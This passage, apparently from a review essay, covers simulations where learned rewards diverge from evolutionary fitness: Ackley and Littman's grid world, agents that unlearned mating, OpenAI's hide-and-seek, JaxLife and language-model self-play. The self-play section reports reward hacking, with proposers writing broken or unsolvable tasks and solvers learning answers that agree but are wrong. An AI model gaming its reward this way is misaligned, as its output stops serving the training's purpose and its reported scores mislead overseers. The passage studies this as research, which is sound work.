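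The researchers tried 54,000 inner rewards and let agents learn from each. The best one favoured half-open boxes as well as eating, and agents with it ate more over their lives than agents with the best reward based on eating alone. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of life, and by then these agents had already practised opening boxes. With some other rewards, agents kept the boxes open even more but did not take the time to eat.

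Selection can therefore favour an inner reward that differs from fitness if agents with limited time learn more from it. Such a reward may have a small goal shortfall from the start and still produce the fittest agents. An experiment on environmental change should therefore measure how much the shortfall changes from its starting value.

### Testing with a rare variant

Fitness depends on what others do. Sotala borrows a biology textbook's example in which some bushes in a population evolve trunks. The new trees shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, so the trees spread. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another, and each produces less fruit than the bushes did. A single bush among trees would be stuck in the shade, yet a researcher who compared a population of bushes with a population of trees would conclude that trunks reduce fitness.

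To measure a behaviour's fitness, a researcher can save the state of the simulation, give the behaviour to a few agents and leave the rest unchanged. The behaviour's fitness is then these agents' average number of surviving offspring. They must be too few to change the world around them, and the other agents must not copy them. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, testing 100 such agents over repeated runs gives an average with a standard error of 0.2.

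The sperm donors also make sense as rare variants. One man who donates as often as possible may have hundreds of children, which is a fair measure of what a man gives up by not donating. If every man donated that often, the number of women looking for a donor would not rise to match, and the average man would gain almost nothing.

Tests with rare variants also need repeating during a run, because their results go out of date as the population changes. For example, some bacteria produce a toxin together with its antidote, which gives them an advantage while their competitors have no defence. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and once the toxin is gone, so does making the antidote. When no bacteria are protected any more, the toxin becomes useful again.

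Usually nobody knows which behaviour is best, so the researcher has to search for it. One practical method is to train some variants with births as their reward, and others on the inherited reward with far more practice than a normal life allows. A poor search for the fittest behaviour will make the total shortfall look smaller than it is.

### Time, crowding and extinction

Counting offspring for one generation can mislead if some offspring do better than others. An agent with four offspring that have one each ends up with four grandchildren, while an agent with two offspring that have three each ends up with six. The idea that small human families leave more descendants in the long run is a claim of this kind, though researchers have found no evidence for it. In a simulation, researchers can follow descendants for several generations, as long as they choose the number in advance. Over very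 many generations, the world may change so much that the result reveals little about the original behaviour.

Many simulations also cap population size to save computing time. Suppose each generation has room for 1,000 agents, and chance decides which newborns survive. If an artefact cuts births from 4 per agent to 1.6, an average of one newborn per agent survives in both cases, so mean fitness appears unchanged. The difference shows up when a rare variant has 4 newborns among agents that have 1.6, because the variant then leaves an average of 2.5 survivors while the others leave one. The cap shrinks the gap from 2.4 offspring to 1.5 but preserves the ratio, so results from a capped simulation should include ratios as well as differences.

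Crowding and food supply can also alter the inner reward. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation in which rewards evolve through births and deaths. Too much food stopped evolution, and sparser food led to smaller rewards for movement. When inner rewards evolve during a run, the researcher has to work out the reward-maximising behaviour for each new reward.

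Extinction does not prove a goal shortfall. If a poison leaves every agent with 0.5 surviving offspring regardless of how the agent behaves, the population will die out with a goal shortfall of zero, because no behaviour would have done better. The same is true of TekhneMakre's gene, which benefits each carrier while shrinking the species. Agents can also die out because they are bad at getting what their inner reward favours, which is a learning shortfall. To find the cause, a researcher can return to a saved state from before the collapse and test whether a rare variant that maximised fitness would have left more offspring than one that maximised reward.

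## Artificial creatures whose learning worked against reproduction

Learning can stop agents from having offspring even if their environment has not changed. This happened in a 2008 simulation in which agents had to decide for themselves whether to mate. An older simulation, from the early 1990s, gave agents inherited goals that could evolve. One population in it lasted a long time and then died out, which the simulation's designers attributed partly to an effect they called shielding.

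### Creatures that inherit their goals

Ackley and Littman's *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992) describes a grid world with food, predators and hiding places. According to Mitchell and Forrest's *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1993), each agent has a store of energy, which it refills by eating. It dies if the store runs too low or a predator kills it. An agent with enough energy can reproduce by copying its own genome, with some mutations, or by combining its genome with a neighbour's. Birth and death rates depend on what the agents do rather than being set by Ackley and Littman.

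Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns the agent's situation into a number for how good that situation is. The action network uses the same information to choose one of four directions to move in. The genome fixes the evaluation network for life, but it sets only the starting weights of the action network, which then change through learning. One step of learning might go like this:

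1. The agent evaluates its situation at 0.3.
2. It moves north, which brings it close to a plant, and evaluates the new situation at 0.6.
3. The evaluation has risen, so the learning rule makes the agent more likely to move north in similar situations. A fall would have made it less likely to.

The evaluation network therefore supplies an inherited inner reward. A mutant whose network gave a low value to being near plants would learn to avoid food as efficiently as other agents learn to find it. It would tend to starve, which is the only way the simulation corrects a bad goal. Offspring inherit the genome but nothing their parents learned.

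These agents control only their movement, so they cannot refuse to reproduce. Learning can reduce their births only indirectly, for example by leading them away from food or towards predators.

### How much learning helped

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations lasted before dying out when they both learned and evolved, only learned, or only evolved. Populations that did both lasted longest, followed closely by those that only learned. Those that only evolved died out much sooner.

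Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment. They criticise the original for reporting few of its settings and giving no learning rates, code or formal description of the networks' inputs. The original also had no confidence intervals or statistical tests. Their version is therefore close to the original but cannot be an exact copy. They ran each type of agent 4,000 times and stopped any run that reached 2,000 steps.

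| Type of agent | Mean survival of the population, in steps | Runs still going at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed networks, with neither | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The three types that Mitchell and Forrest describe finished in the same order as in the original. More surprisingly, populations that only evolved died out an average of 27 steps sooner than populations that wandered at random. Each mean has a standard error of about 5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Evolution lengthened the survival of agents that learned by 61 steps but shortened the survival of agents that did not by 69. The short runs may explain why selection achieved so little, but not why it did harm.

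Learning by itself added 109 steps, even though selection could not improve the goals the agents were learning to pursue. Learning may have helped by breaking bad habits. In this version, an agent loses a tenth of its full health when it walks into a wall, and an agent with a fixed network may walk into the same wall until it dies.

How long populations survived also depended on how agents represented their behaviour. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, and populations of these agents survived for 1,277 steps on average with both learning and evolution. With learning alone they survived for 1,149 steps, longer than the neural agents did with both. A result about learning and evolution from one kind of agent may therefore not hold for another.

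### The Baldwin effect

Learned skills do not enter the genome, but learning can still influence which genes spread. Hinton and Nowlan showed this with a simple model in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each agent has 20 switches, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations is useful. Each gene fixes a switch on, fixes it off, or leaves it open for the agent to set by guessing. The agent gets 1,000 guesses, and the sooner it finds the right combination, the higher its fitness.

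Without learning, an agent with 19 correct switches does no better than an agent with none, so selection cannot favor the agent that is closer to the solution. With learning, an agent with ten correct switches and ten open ones needs 1,024 guesses on average and has about a 62% chance of succeeding within its 1,000 guesses. An agent with 15 correct and five open needs only 32 on average, so each additional correct gene improves fitness. In the simulations, evolution with learning produced agents born with all 20 switches correct, which evolution without learning never did.

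In the Baldwin effect, proposed by the psychologist James Mark Baldwin in 1896, agents that can learn a useful behaviour survive, which allows time for genes to evolve that produce the behaviour from birth. Mitchell and Forrest add that the behaviour must stay useful for long enough and must not be so easy to learn that being born with it brings no advantage. A population that keeps remaking its world may not meet the first condition, because the best behaviour could change before any gene for it had spread.

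In Hinton and Nowlan's model the experimenter decided when an agent had found the answer, so the agents had no goals that could evolve. Ackley and Littman's agents had goals that could evolve, and the researchers tracked the genes concerned with food. Early in the run, the genes for valuing nearby food were almost the same across the population, while the genes for the agents' first movements varied. Later, the agents tended to be born with a habit of approaching food, and the genes for valuing it varied more.

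Ackley and Littman interpreted this as the Baldwin effect. In their account, an agent at first had to value food to learn to approach it, but once approaching food was innate, selection for that value weakened. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

### Shielding

The outline of *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* attributes one population's long survival partly to the Baldwin effect and its eventual extinction partly to shielding. It does not specify which genes were shielded from selection or how this contributed to the extinction. Mitchell and Forrest also mention shielding but don't explain it.

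The name suggests that something stopped selection from removing harmful genes, which could happen in two ways. Agents that learn well can make up for poor innate movements, so the genes for those movements may get worse. Agents with good innate movements can get by with a poor evaluation network, in which case the genes for their goals may get worse. The greater variety in the food-valuing genes fits what we would expect from deteriorating goals, but it isn't evidence that the deterioration killed the population.

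Bad goals would be the more dangerous of the two for a population that keeps learning. Suppose the best possible behaviour leaves 4 surviving offspring, the agents' innate behaviour leaves 3.5, and the behaviour favoured by their deteriorated evaluation network leaves only 1. The goal shortfall (the fitness lost by maximising inner reward instead of fitness) is 4 − 1 = 3. An agent that still follows its innate behaviour has a learning shortfall of 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, so its total loss is only 0.5 offspring. The population would look healthy, but agents that lived longer or learned faster would move from 3.5 offspring towards 1.

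The reward in this design is the change in an agent's evaluation from one step to the next, so the total reward over a life equals the last evaluation minus the first. If two agents started from the same evaluation, one that spent its life beside a predator and ended it beside a plant would get the same total as one that was near plants throughout. The average evaluation over an agent's whole life is a more sensible measure for finding the behaviour that best serves its goals.

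### Agents that unlearned mating

In Griffioen, Smit and Eiben's *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (2008), agents choose whether to mate. One agent proposes and a nearby agent can accept, provided both are at least 1,000 steps old. Each parent then gives a third of its energy to the child. No agent lives longer than 7,300 steps.

The world was a grid of 200 by 200 squares with 500 agents, 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. A poisonous plant drained twice as much energy as an edible one supplied. The agents were born knowing how to look for food, but not which kind to eat. An agent that ate plants in proportion to their numbers would lose an average of two-thirds of an edible plant's energy per meal. To avoid losing energy overall, more than two-thirds of the plants it ate had to be edible, because moving around also used energy.

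Agents inherited preferences for different actions and could adjust them by learning, but they did not pass on what they learned. Young agents chose actions at random half of the time, and this share fell to 5% by the age of 2,000 steps. In the first learning condition, the reward for an action was the energy the agent gained or lost by taking it.

Agents gained energy only by eating edible plants. Every other action used energy, and mating usually used the most, so the agents learned not to mate. Mating agreements fell towards zero, and the population had nearly died out after about 15,000 steps. Some mating continued because an agent had to try it at least once to learn that it used so much energy, and because agents sometimes chose it at random.

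Agents mated about once every 3,000 steps. At that rate, an agent that lived to the maximum age would mate about twice in its 6,300 fertile steps. Each child has two parents, so two matings per agent are just enough to replace the population. The average age was about 1,000 steps, so few agents can have lived long enough to mate twice at that rate.

The reward-maximising behaviour here is to eat well and never mate, which leaves no offspring. The goal shortfall is therefore the largest it can be, equal to all the offspring an agent could have had. The learning shortfall is negative because the offspring they did have came from the agents' experiments and random choices, so better learners would have died out sooner.

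The reward left out reproduction from the first step, and births fell as the agents became better at pursuing it. No new invention or change in the environment caused the decline. A simulation testing the effect of inventions therefore needs a comparison population that learns for just as long without inventing anything. Otherwise, a researcher could blame the inventions for a decline that learning would have caused anyway.

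The populations that evolved without learning did even worse, dying out after about 1,000 steps. However, selection had almost no time to work in these populations. The first agents started at random ages of up to 365 steps, so the oldest could not mate until about step 635, when most of the time before extinction had already passed. The result shows that learning kept agents alive until adulthood, but not how well evolution alone would have done with more time.

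### A reward for mating

Griffioen and colleagues then stopped counting the energy cost of mating in the agents' reward. Instead, they gave mating a fixed reward of 0, 10,000 or 1,000,000, although it still used a third of each parent's energy. The populations survived at all three values.

A mating reward of zero was enough because walking and resting both had negative rewards, which made mating the best option whenever there was nothing good to eat. At higher mating rewards, the agents mated more and the population became better at choosing edible plants. More births probably helped by giving selection more agents to act on.

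The researchers compare the added reward to an orgasm, which makes mating attractive despite its drawbacks. The reward removes much of the goal shortfall, because an agent that seeks reward now has offspring. But it could also be set too high. An agent that mated five times in a row without eating would have 13% of its energy left, and a reward that encouraged this could lead to starvation. Griffioen and colleagues suggest there may be a best value, which evolution could find if the genome encoded the size of the reward.

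### The hiding effect

The agents that could learn survived because they learned that doing nothing saves energy, and they did it often. They did not survive by eating better, since for the first 1,000 steps they chose edible plants about as often as agents that could not learn. Their inactivity also protected genes that selection would otherwise have removed.

Biologists and computer scientists call this the hiding effect. Suppose one agent is born with a tendency to choose edible plants 70% of the time and another 45%. If neither can learn, the second starves and its genes disappear. If both learn to rest instead of eating bad food, both survive to mate, and selection barely favors one over the other. The Baldwin effect and the hiding effect can occur in the same population. Learning speeds up evolution when it lets selection act on small genetic improvements, as in Hinton and Nowlan's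 model, and slows it down when it hides genetic differences from selection.

To test whether learning was hiding bad genes from selection, Griffioen and colleagues needed a world in which evolution alone could keep a population alive. They reduced the poison so that a poisonous plant drained only as much energy as an edible one supplied. An agent could now maintain its energy if half the plants it ate were edible, ignoring the energy it spent moving. Populations survived with and without learning. Those without learning sooner became good at choosing food and stored more energy, as one would expect if such hiding occurred.

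The learners also mated much less often. This difference appeared within the first 5,000 steps, when the two kinds of population were the same size and equally good at choosing food. The researchers think the learners divided their efforts between eating and mating because both brought reward, while evolution favored reproduction. If so, the learners had a goal shortfall even in a world where they could survive. But they may also have been poor at getting that reward, which would be a learning shortfall.

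The populations without learning later became worse at choosing food. The researchers had limited numbers to about 2,000 agents to save computing time. Once a population reached that limit, its members had huge stores of energy, and eating the right plants no longer mattered much. Selection began to favour agents that did little except try to mate. The agents had partly caused this change in selection themselves, by growing in number and storing energy, but the researchers had chosen the limit.

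### Rewards that can evolve

The researchers chose the energy reward, so its failure does not show that evolution would produce a reward with the same flaw. Agents that inherited a strong dislike of mating would leave few descendants to inherit it. Testing how well inner rewards match fitness when selection shapes them requires a simulation in which the rewards evolve.

Batali and Grundy (1996) used three small worlds in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, each with 16 possible states and four actions. In one of them, the state is a row of four bits, each 0 or 1, and every action flips one bit. An agent gains a point of fitness when exactly two bits are 1 and loses a point when three or four are. Because it has to flip a bit at every step, it can't stay at two 1s. The best it can do is alternate between two 1s and one 1, which averages half a point per step.

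In some of the simulations, the agents evolved motivations accurate enough for learning to improve their fitness. These motivations also contained systematic distortions, many of which helped, for example by making important features of the world easier to learn. Singh and colleagues similarly found that the best reward for their box-opening agents differed from fitness.

Batali and Grundy also note that Ackley and Littman gave their agents an easier problem. Each of those agents had an evaluation network that received its health and energy as direct inputs, and these determined which agents died and which reproduced. A network could do quite well by valuing both highly. Batali and Grundy's agents had no such clues about which features of the world affected their fitness.

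Evolution may also correct a reward that has favoured harmful behaviour. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a population whose reward function kept changing while its members learned. The population gave up a behaviour that the reward had favoured at first but that turned out to be harmful, and it responded appropriately to new items in its environment. However, if agents can invent things faster than their rewards can change, the rewards may always be out of date.

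Neither Ackley and Littman's agents nor those of Griffioen and colleagues had any culture to speed up invention. Each agent learned only from its own experience, and what it learned was lost when it died. NEW TIES, the software Griffioen and colleagues used, could also simulate social learning, but they left social learning out of this study.

*The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution* (Marriott and Chebib, 2014) describes a simulated colony of agents that could evolve, learn for themselves and learn from others. Marriott and Chebib found strong selection for both kinds of learning when these were useful, and this could suppress selection for reproduction. Social learning can therefore work against reproduction without any agent learning to avoid mating, if selection for learning well outweighs selection for having more offspring.

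## Hide-and-seek agents that created new problems for one another

Ackley and Littman chose the predators in their grid world, and Griffioen and colleagues chose the poisonous plants, but competing agents also create problems for one another. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at the AI company OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in rooms with movable boxes and ramps. Each team's new strategies made the other team's old ones fail, and over hundreds of millions of games the agents learned to use the boxes and ramps as tools without any reward for touching them.

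### Autocurricula

The idea behind the experiment comes from Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They imagine a player alone at a Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player adds white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

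In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges to help an agent learn. In an autocurriculum, the agents produce the sequence themselves, because each agent's new strategy changes what works for the others. Agents keep exploring even without curiosity, because when a strategy that used to bring the most reward starts to bring less, they learn another.

An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies. If one player settles on rock, the other learns paper, the first learns scissors, and play soon returns to rock. Leibo and colleagues note that successful training methods avoid this by making agents play against many older versions of themselves. They suggest that long cultural memory also prevented such cycles in humans and allowed inventions to build up.

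They call a challenge "exogenous" if it comes from a rival, and "endogenous" if it comes from conflict among a unit's own parts, as when cancer cells multiply at the body's expense. This distinction differs from the one between imposed and self-made change. When seekers learn to climb into forts, hiders face an exogenous challenge, but the change is self-made for the whole population of hiders and seekers because its own members caused it.

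### The game and its six stages

Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and a random layout of walls. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward. In each later step, every hider gets +1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise, and seekers get the opposite. Agents that stray too far outside the play area get −10.

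All the agents run copies of one neural network, and each copy's input includes its team. They learn by self-play, so a team's opponents improve as it does. The training algorithm makes the network more likely to repeat choices that led to more reward.

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls and lock them in place |
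| About 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the fort |
| Later | Hiders lock the spare boxes too |

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy, ramp defence, to be the last, but the seekers then learned to ride boxes, which the researchers call box surfing. This works because an agent can push itself along even when it is not touching the ground, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The hiders responded by trying to lock everything, which was only partly successful. Their average reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

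These stages did not appear under all conditions. In the standard setup, each small update to the network used 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving that number made little difference to how many games the agents needed to reach ramp defence. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached it in the games allotted, according to OpenAI's post about the work. Less varied games also led to fewer stages. Without walls, teams of varying size got through four stages, but a single hider facing a single seeker got through only two. A population that never invents something harmful may therefore have had too little training or too uniform a world.

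### How far the skills carried over

Baker and colleagues compared competition with intrinsic motivation, which rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely or never been in. When the reward was based only on the positions of boxes, agents moved boxes a lot. When it also included rotation and speed, or covered everything an agent could observe, they moved boxes much less. Intrinsic motivation therefore relied on someone deciding in advance which features were interesting, whereas competition led agents to use the boxes without that help.

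The researchers then tested the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks, retraining them for four. On three, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point, they learned faster and scored higher than agents trained by exploration or from scratch, though not by much. To test whether the agents could count hidden boxes, the researchers left their networks unchanged and trained only a small add-on to read the count from their memory. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse on this task than agents trained by exploration. On building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same score as agents trained from scratch but took slightly longer, despite having built forts in millions of games. Agents taken from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. Little of the fort-building skill the agents had learned in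 the game transferred to other tasks.

### What lasts from one game to the next

A locked fort is a self-made change to the environment that lasts until the end of a game. Seekers have to deal with it as they would a wall, but the next game starts with a new room and loose boxes. The agents' strategies are also self-made changes, and they persist between games because the network keeps what it has learned. Seekers still encounter forts after 200 million games only because hiders rebuild them each time.

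Nothing therefore accumulates in the world, and no agent ever finds or improves a fort that earlier agents left behind. A beaver's dam can hold back water after the beaver dies, but these forts would disappear if the hiders forgot how to build them. The agents also cannot make new kinds of object, and Baker and colleagues thought this version of the game was unlikely to produce a seventh stage. Simulations such as JaxLife, in which evolving agents alter the terrain, come closer to human technology in this respect.

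The experiment also lacks a control for who made the change. Training a new team against recorded opponents would show whether agents need rivals that respond to them or only need to face the same strategies in the same order.

### What the game shows about goals

The agents learn to increase the visibility reward, which is also the outer objective. Because there is no separate inner reward, the goal shortfall is zero however the agents rearrange the room. Seekers lost reward when hiders built forts, but at least part of that loss was a learning shortfall, because the room already contained ramps that would have got them inside.

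Box surfing surprised the designers, but it earned the reward they had specified. The same was true of a strategy in another version of the game, where seekers gained reward by eating food pellets and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

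The trained network might still pursue something other than visibility, like the maze agent that heads for red objects instead of doors. The five transfer tasks could not reveal this, because the researchers retrained the agents on a new reward in four of them, and in the counting task the agents only watched boxes move. A better test would put a seeker in a room with an empty fort and a hider standing in the open. If the seeker climbed into the fort, it would have learned to enter forts rather than to find hiders.

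Abdel Sadek and colleagues did test which goal their cheese-seeking mice learned. When training mazes were chosen at random, the mice went to the cheese's usual corner instead of to the cheese, unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. In other runs, a second program favoured mazes in which the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score. It picked mazes with the cheese elsewhere far more often than chance, and the mice learned to go to the cheese even when only 1% of the available mazes had it elsewhere. The method can fail when the program misjudges the shortfall. In a harder game with keys and chests, one version did worse than training on random mazes.

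New challenges can therefore correct a goal if they expose its faults and the true reward is available for training. Under the search hypothesis, a population instead moves towards whatever yields the most inner reward, and only the slow outer loop counteracts this.

Another way to bring evolution into an autocurriculum is to base the reward on fitness. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) add other agents' payoffs to each agent's own, weighted by the share of genes the two agents have in common. So far their agents have only played simple cooperation games on fixed networks, and they plan to add an evolving population later. Because the reward stands for fitness, a goal shortfall also cannot occur in this design.

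### Opponents and knowledge that last

Recent work has preserved more of what agents produce. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in a shared computer memory. Each round searched for a program that could beat the champions of earlier rounds, which were kept unchanged in an archive. Lengthening the archive from one past champion to ten reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%, which supports the idea that memory keeps an autocurriculum from returning to the same strategies. Over the rounds, champions also did better against human-written programs they had not faced before. The archive changed the opponents, but the goal was still to win.

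*OpenKAGE* (2026) describes agents in the video game Minecraft that share lasting knowledge. Each agent reviews its experience at the end of a game day, and the system regularly merges what the agents have learned into a store they can all use. The knowledge builds up, but each agent plays in its own copy of the world. No agent can use up another's resources or leave buildings for it, so the agents do not create problems for one another as hiders and seekers do.

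### Self-play with language models

The word "autocurriculum" now also covers tasks that an outside model chooses. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026), a model analyzes videos of agents playing the strategy game StarCraft and picks their next battle. The sequence of battles would change if the agents played differently, so it passes the practical test for self-made change, but the outside model's choices drive it rather than the agents' own reward.

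Much current work uses a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. One language model may fill both roles. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common reward for the proposer: one minus the share of attempts that succeed, on tasks that the solver solves only some of the time. A task solved in two attempts out of eight would earn 0.75. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that rewarding proposers for suitably difficult tasks often leads them to write broken or unsolvable ones, and adds a filter to remove them. This is a small example of what the search hypothesis predicts, since the proposer fills the solver's world with tasks that raise the proposer's reward but don't serve the purpose of the training.

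Self-play can still improve a model, although it may not be the main source of the gain. *GameSmith* (2026) reports training a small language model on 336 variants of machine-written games. The model's average score on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 when it learned from a larger model's self-play, and then to 64.9 through its own. Stability is a bigger problem. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the normal outcome if either task filtering or the link between reward and reality fails.

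The survey's conclusion draws on an experiment that comes closer than hide-and-seek to having a separate inner reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short Python programs and predict their output. Accepted programs stayed in a pool used for later training. In some runs, the solver was rewarded according to how much its 16 answers to a problem agreed, whether or not they were correct. A filter could restrict the pool to programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

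Solvers rewarded for agreement raised their accuracy from about 14% to 67% with the filter. Without it, they learned within about 200 training steps to give answers that nearly always agreed but were nearly always wrong. Solvers rewarded for correct answers also collapsed without the filter, because the pool filled with programs whose output was ambiguous. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in a simpler language in which every valid program has exactly one output. There, unfiltered solvers rewarded for correctness stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% or 18%, depending on how the proposer was rewarded. This is better evidence that the reward for agreement caused the loss of accuracy.

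On well-formed problems, a solver that was always right and one that was consistently wrong both earned the highest reward, because each always agreed with itself. Maximising the reward could therefore produce a solver that was always right, always wrong or anything in between, and the filter helped determine which behaviour training reached.

The damage was also slow to appear in test accuracy. When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. When it let through 40%, test accuracy on predicting outputs was below 1%.

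Pu and colleagues argue that self-play amplifies errors because bad tasks affect which tasks the proposer writes next. As evidence, they compare their experiment with other researchers' studies of fixed tasks, but those studies differed from theirs in more than who wrote the tasks. They did not train a fresh solver on an exact copy of another run's task pool, so the experiment does not show how much of the harm came from the feedback and how much from the bad tasks themselves.

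## JaxLife and other evolving populations that reshape their world

*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial-life simulator in which agents can change the land in ways that outlast them, so later generations have to live on the altered land. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the forts vanished after every game. Lu and colleagues wanted to evolve agents that could build up culture and technology over many generations, as humans did.

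### Agents, land and robots

The world is a grid of cells, each of which holds some energy and gains more at its own rate. The energy an action uses also varies from cell to cell. Agents survive by eating the energy in the cells, and an agent that has saved enough can reproduce without a partner. Its child gets a copy of its neural network with small random changes. The outer loop is the resulting selection, in which agents that eat well and reproduce frequently leave more copies of their networks.

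An agent's network weights stay fixed for life, but its recurrent memory carries information from one step to the next, so the agent can react differently when it sees the same thing twice. Agents can also send messages to their neighbours and use energy to terraform, for example to make a cell produce more food.

The world also contains robots, which can take the same actions as agents but use no energy, never reproduce and act several times for each turn an agent takes. An agent programs a robot by sending it a message, and the robot keeps that program until another message replaces it, so a programmed robot is an artefact that can outlast its programmer. The language-model agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) also make artefacts. Lu and colleagues wrote several useful programs by hand, including one that sends robots across the map to make it more fertile. They also proved that robots in an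 infinitely large world could perform any computation, but they expected evolved agents to start with much simpler programs.

### The diagonal strips

The main run had 128 agents and 32 robots and lasted 65,536 steps. The land looked random at first. Then the agents began to build diagonal strips of fertile land and travel along them. Robots moved along the same strips and helped raise food production, and energy use jumped. Later the strips collapsed and energy use fell.

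Lu and colleagues do not explain the collapse, but the rules of the world could easily produce one. Every cell slowly returns to a base state unless something maintains it. Suppose a cell loses 1% of its added fertility at each step, and agents add 0.02 units per step. The added fertility levels off at 2 units, and if the agents stop, half of it is gone after 69 steps. Cells that can hold more energy return to their base state faster. If such a cell loses 2% per step, the same work maintains only 1 unit, and half of that is gone 35 steps after the agents stop. A mutation that made agents or robots work slightly less regularly could therefore undo a strip quickly.

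The land can also change much faster than the agents' networks. Selection acts only through births and deaths, but agents can terraform at every step, and a single message can set a robot to work with no further effort from the agent. A few agents could transform a region within one lifetime and leave it to descendants whose networks had evolved on different land.

### Larger populations

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of agents. After 18,000 steps, the smallest populations had made no clear pattern, while larger ones had made large-scale patterns such as the stripes. With 256 agents, energy use repeatedly rose and then fell sharply because the agents exhausted their main source of food. The land's average fertility tended to fall, although it stayed roughly constant in smaller populations. The number of living agents dropped noticeably at one point, but the population never died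 out.

Energy use was fairly steady in the runs with fewer than 256 agents, so the jump in the main run may not be typical of a population of 128. Lu and colleagues warn that results can vary wildly with the starting conditions.

To study communication, they measured how much a small change in an incoming message changed an agent's actions. This sensitivity rose gradually in most runs but stayed near zero with 256 agents, perhaps because agents learned to ignore messages from so many unpredictable neighbours. The measure shows that messages affected behaviour, but not that they carried useful information, so it is weak evidence of culture.

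### Separating the two kinds of change

Environmental change in JaxLife is both imposed and self-made. The simulator slowly alters the base map, somewhat like a changing climate, and would do so even if the world were empty. The self-made changes come from terraforming, eating and the work of programmed robots.

A researcher could isolate self-made change by stopping the base map from drifting and keeping everything else the same. Cells would still return to their base state, but that state would stay fixed.

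Isolating imposed change is harder. It would require a run in which the map keeps drifting but terraforming by agents and robots has no effect. Agents should still spend energy on terraforming, because otherwise they would also have more energy for reproduction. Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, used a sham control of this kind for agents that secrete a chemical, and found no difference in complexity.

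Even then, agents would change the world by eating. Refilling each cell immediately would prevent this, but it would also remove the scarcity that drives selection. It would be better to supply food on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much the agents eat. Because runs differ so much, each setting would need many runs, with the same set of starting conditions used for every setting.

### No inner reward

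JaxLife agents have no inner reward separate from selection. An agent dies when it runs out of energy, but no signal prompts it to change its network to gain more. A researcher could still compare the number of offspring an agent had with the most it could have had, but could not divide the difference into a goal shortfall and a learning shortfall, because the agent has no reward to maximise. If agents kept tending a strip that no longer fed them, they would be following an outdated inherited habit.

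A recurrent network might evolve something that works like a goal, but a researcher would have to find it inside the network before working out which behaviour served it best. A simpler approach is to let agents inherit a reward function and learn from it, as Ackley and Littman's agents did. Lu and colleagues list evolving a reward function as future work, and also suggest adding near-extinctions, which might encourage agents to store information for later generations.

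### Eating faster than evolving

In two other simulations without rewards, populations use up their food before they have evolved to manage without it. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) simulates thousands of agents foraging in a world that never resets. Food grows back faster where there is more food nearby, so eating everything in one place delays its return. Three of five runs collapsed after several generations. In the run the researchers analysed most closely, the agents multiplied until they had nearly exhausted the food, and then more restrained foraging evolved. When the researchers tested 50 of the evolved agents alone, nine ate less readily where food was plentiful and stayed close to the food while it spread.

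In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) ran populations of more than 60,000 agents, compared with JaxLife's maximum of 256. The agents need water, energy and biomass, the material from which they make offspring. Early in a run, agents living in water multiplied and ate most of the biomass there before any had evolved to survive for long on land. Some behaviours, such as long trips inland for food, emerged more reliably in larger worlds. Greater scale may therefore reduce JaxLife's variability, although these agents, unlike JaxLife's, have no memory and cannot program robots.

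### Building a niche that kills its builders
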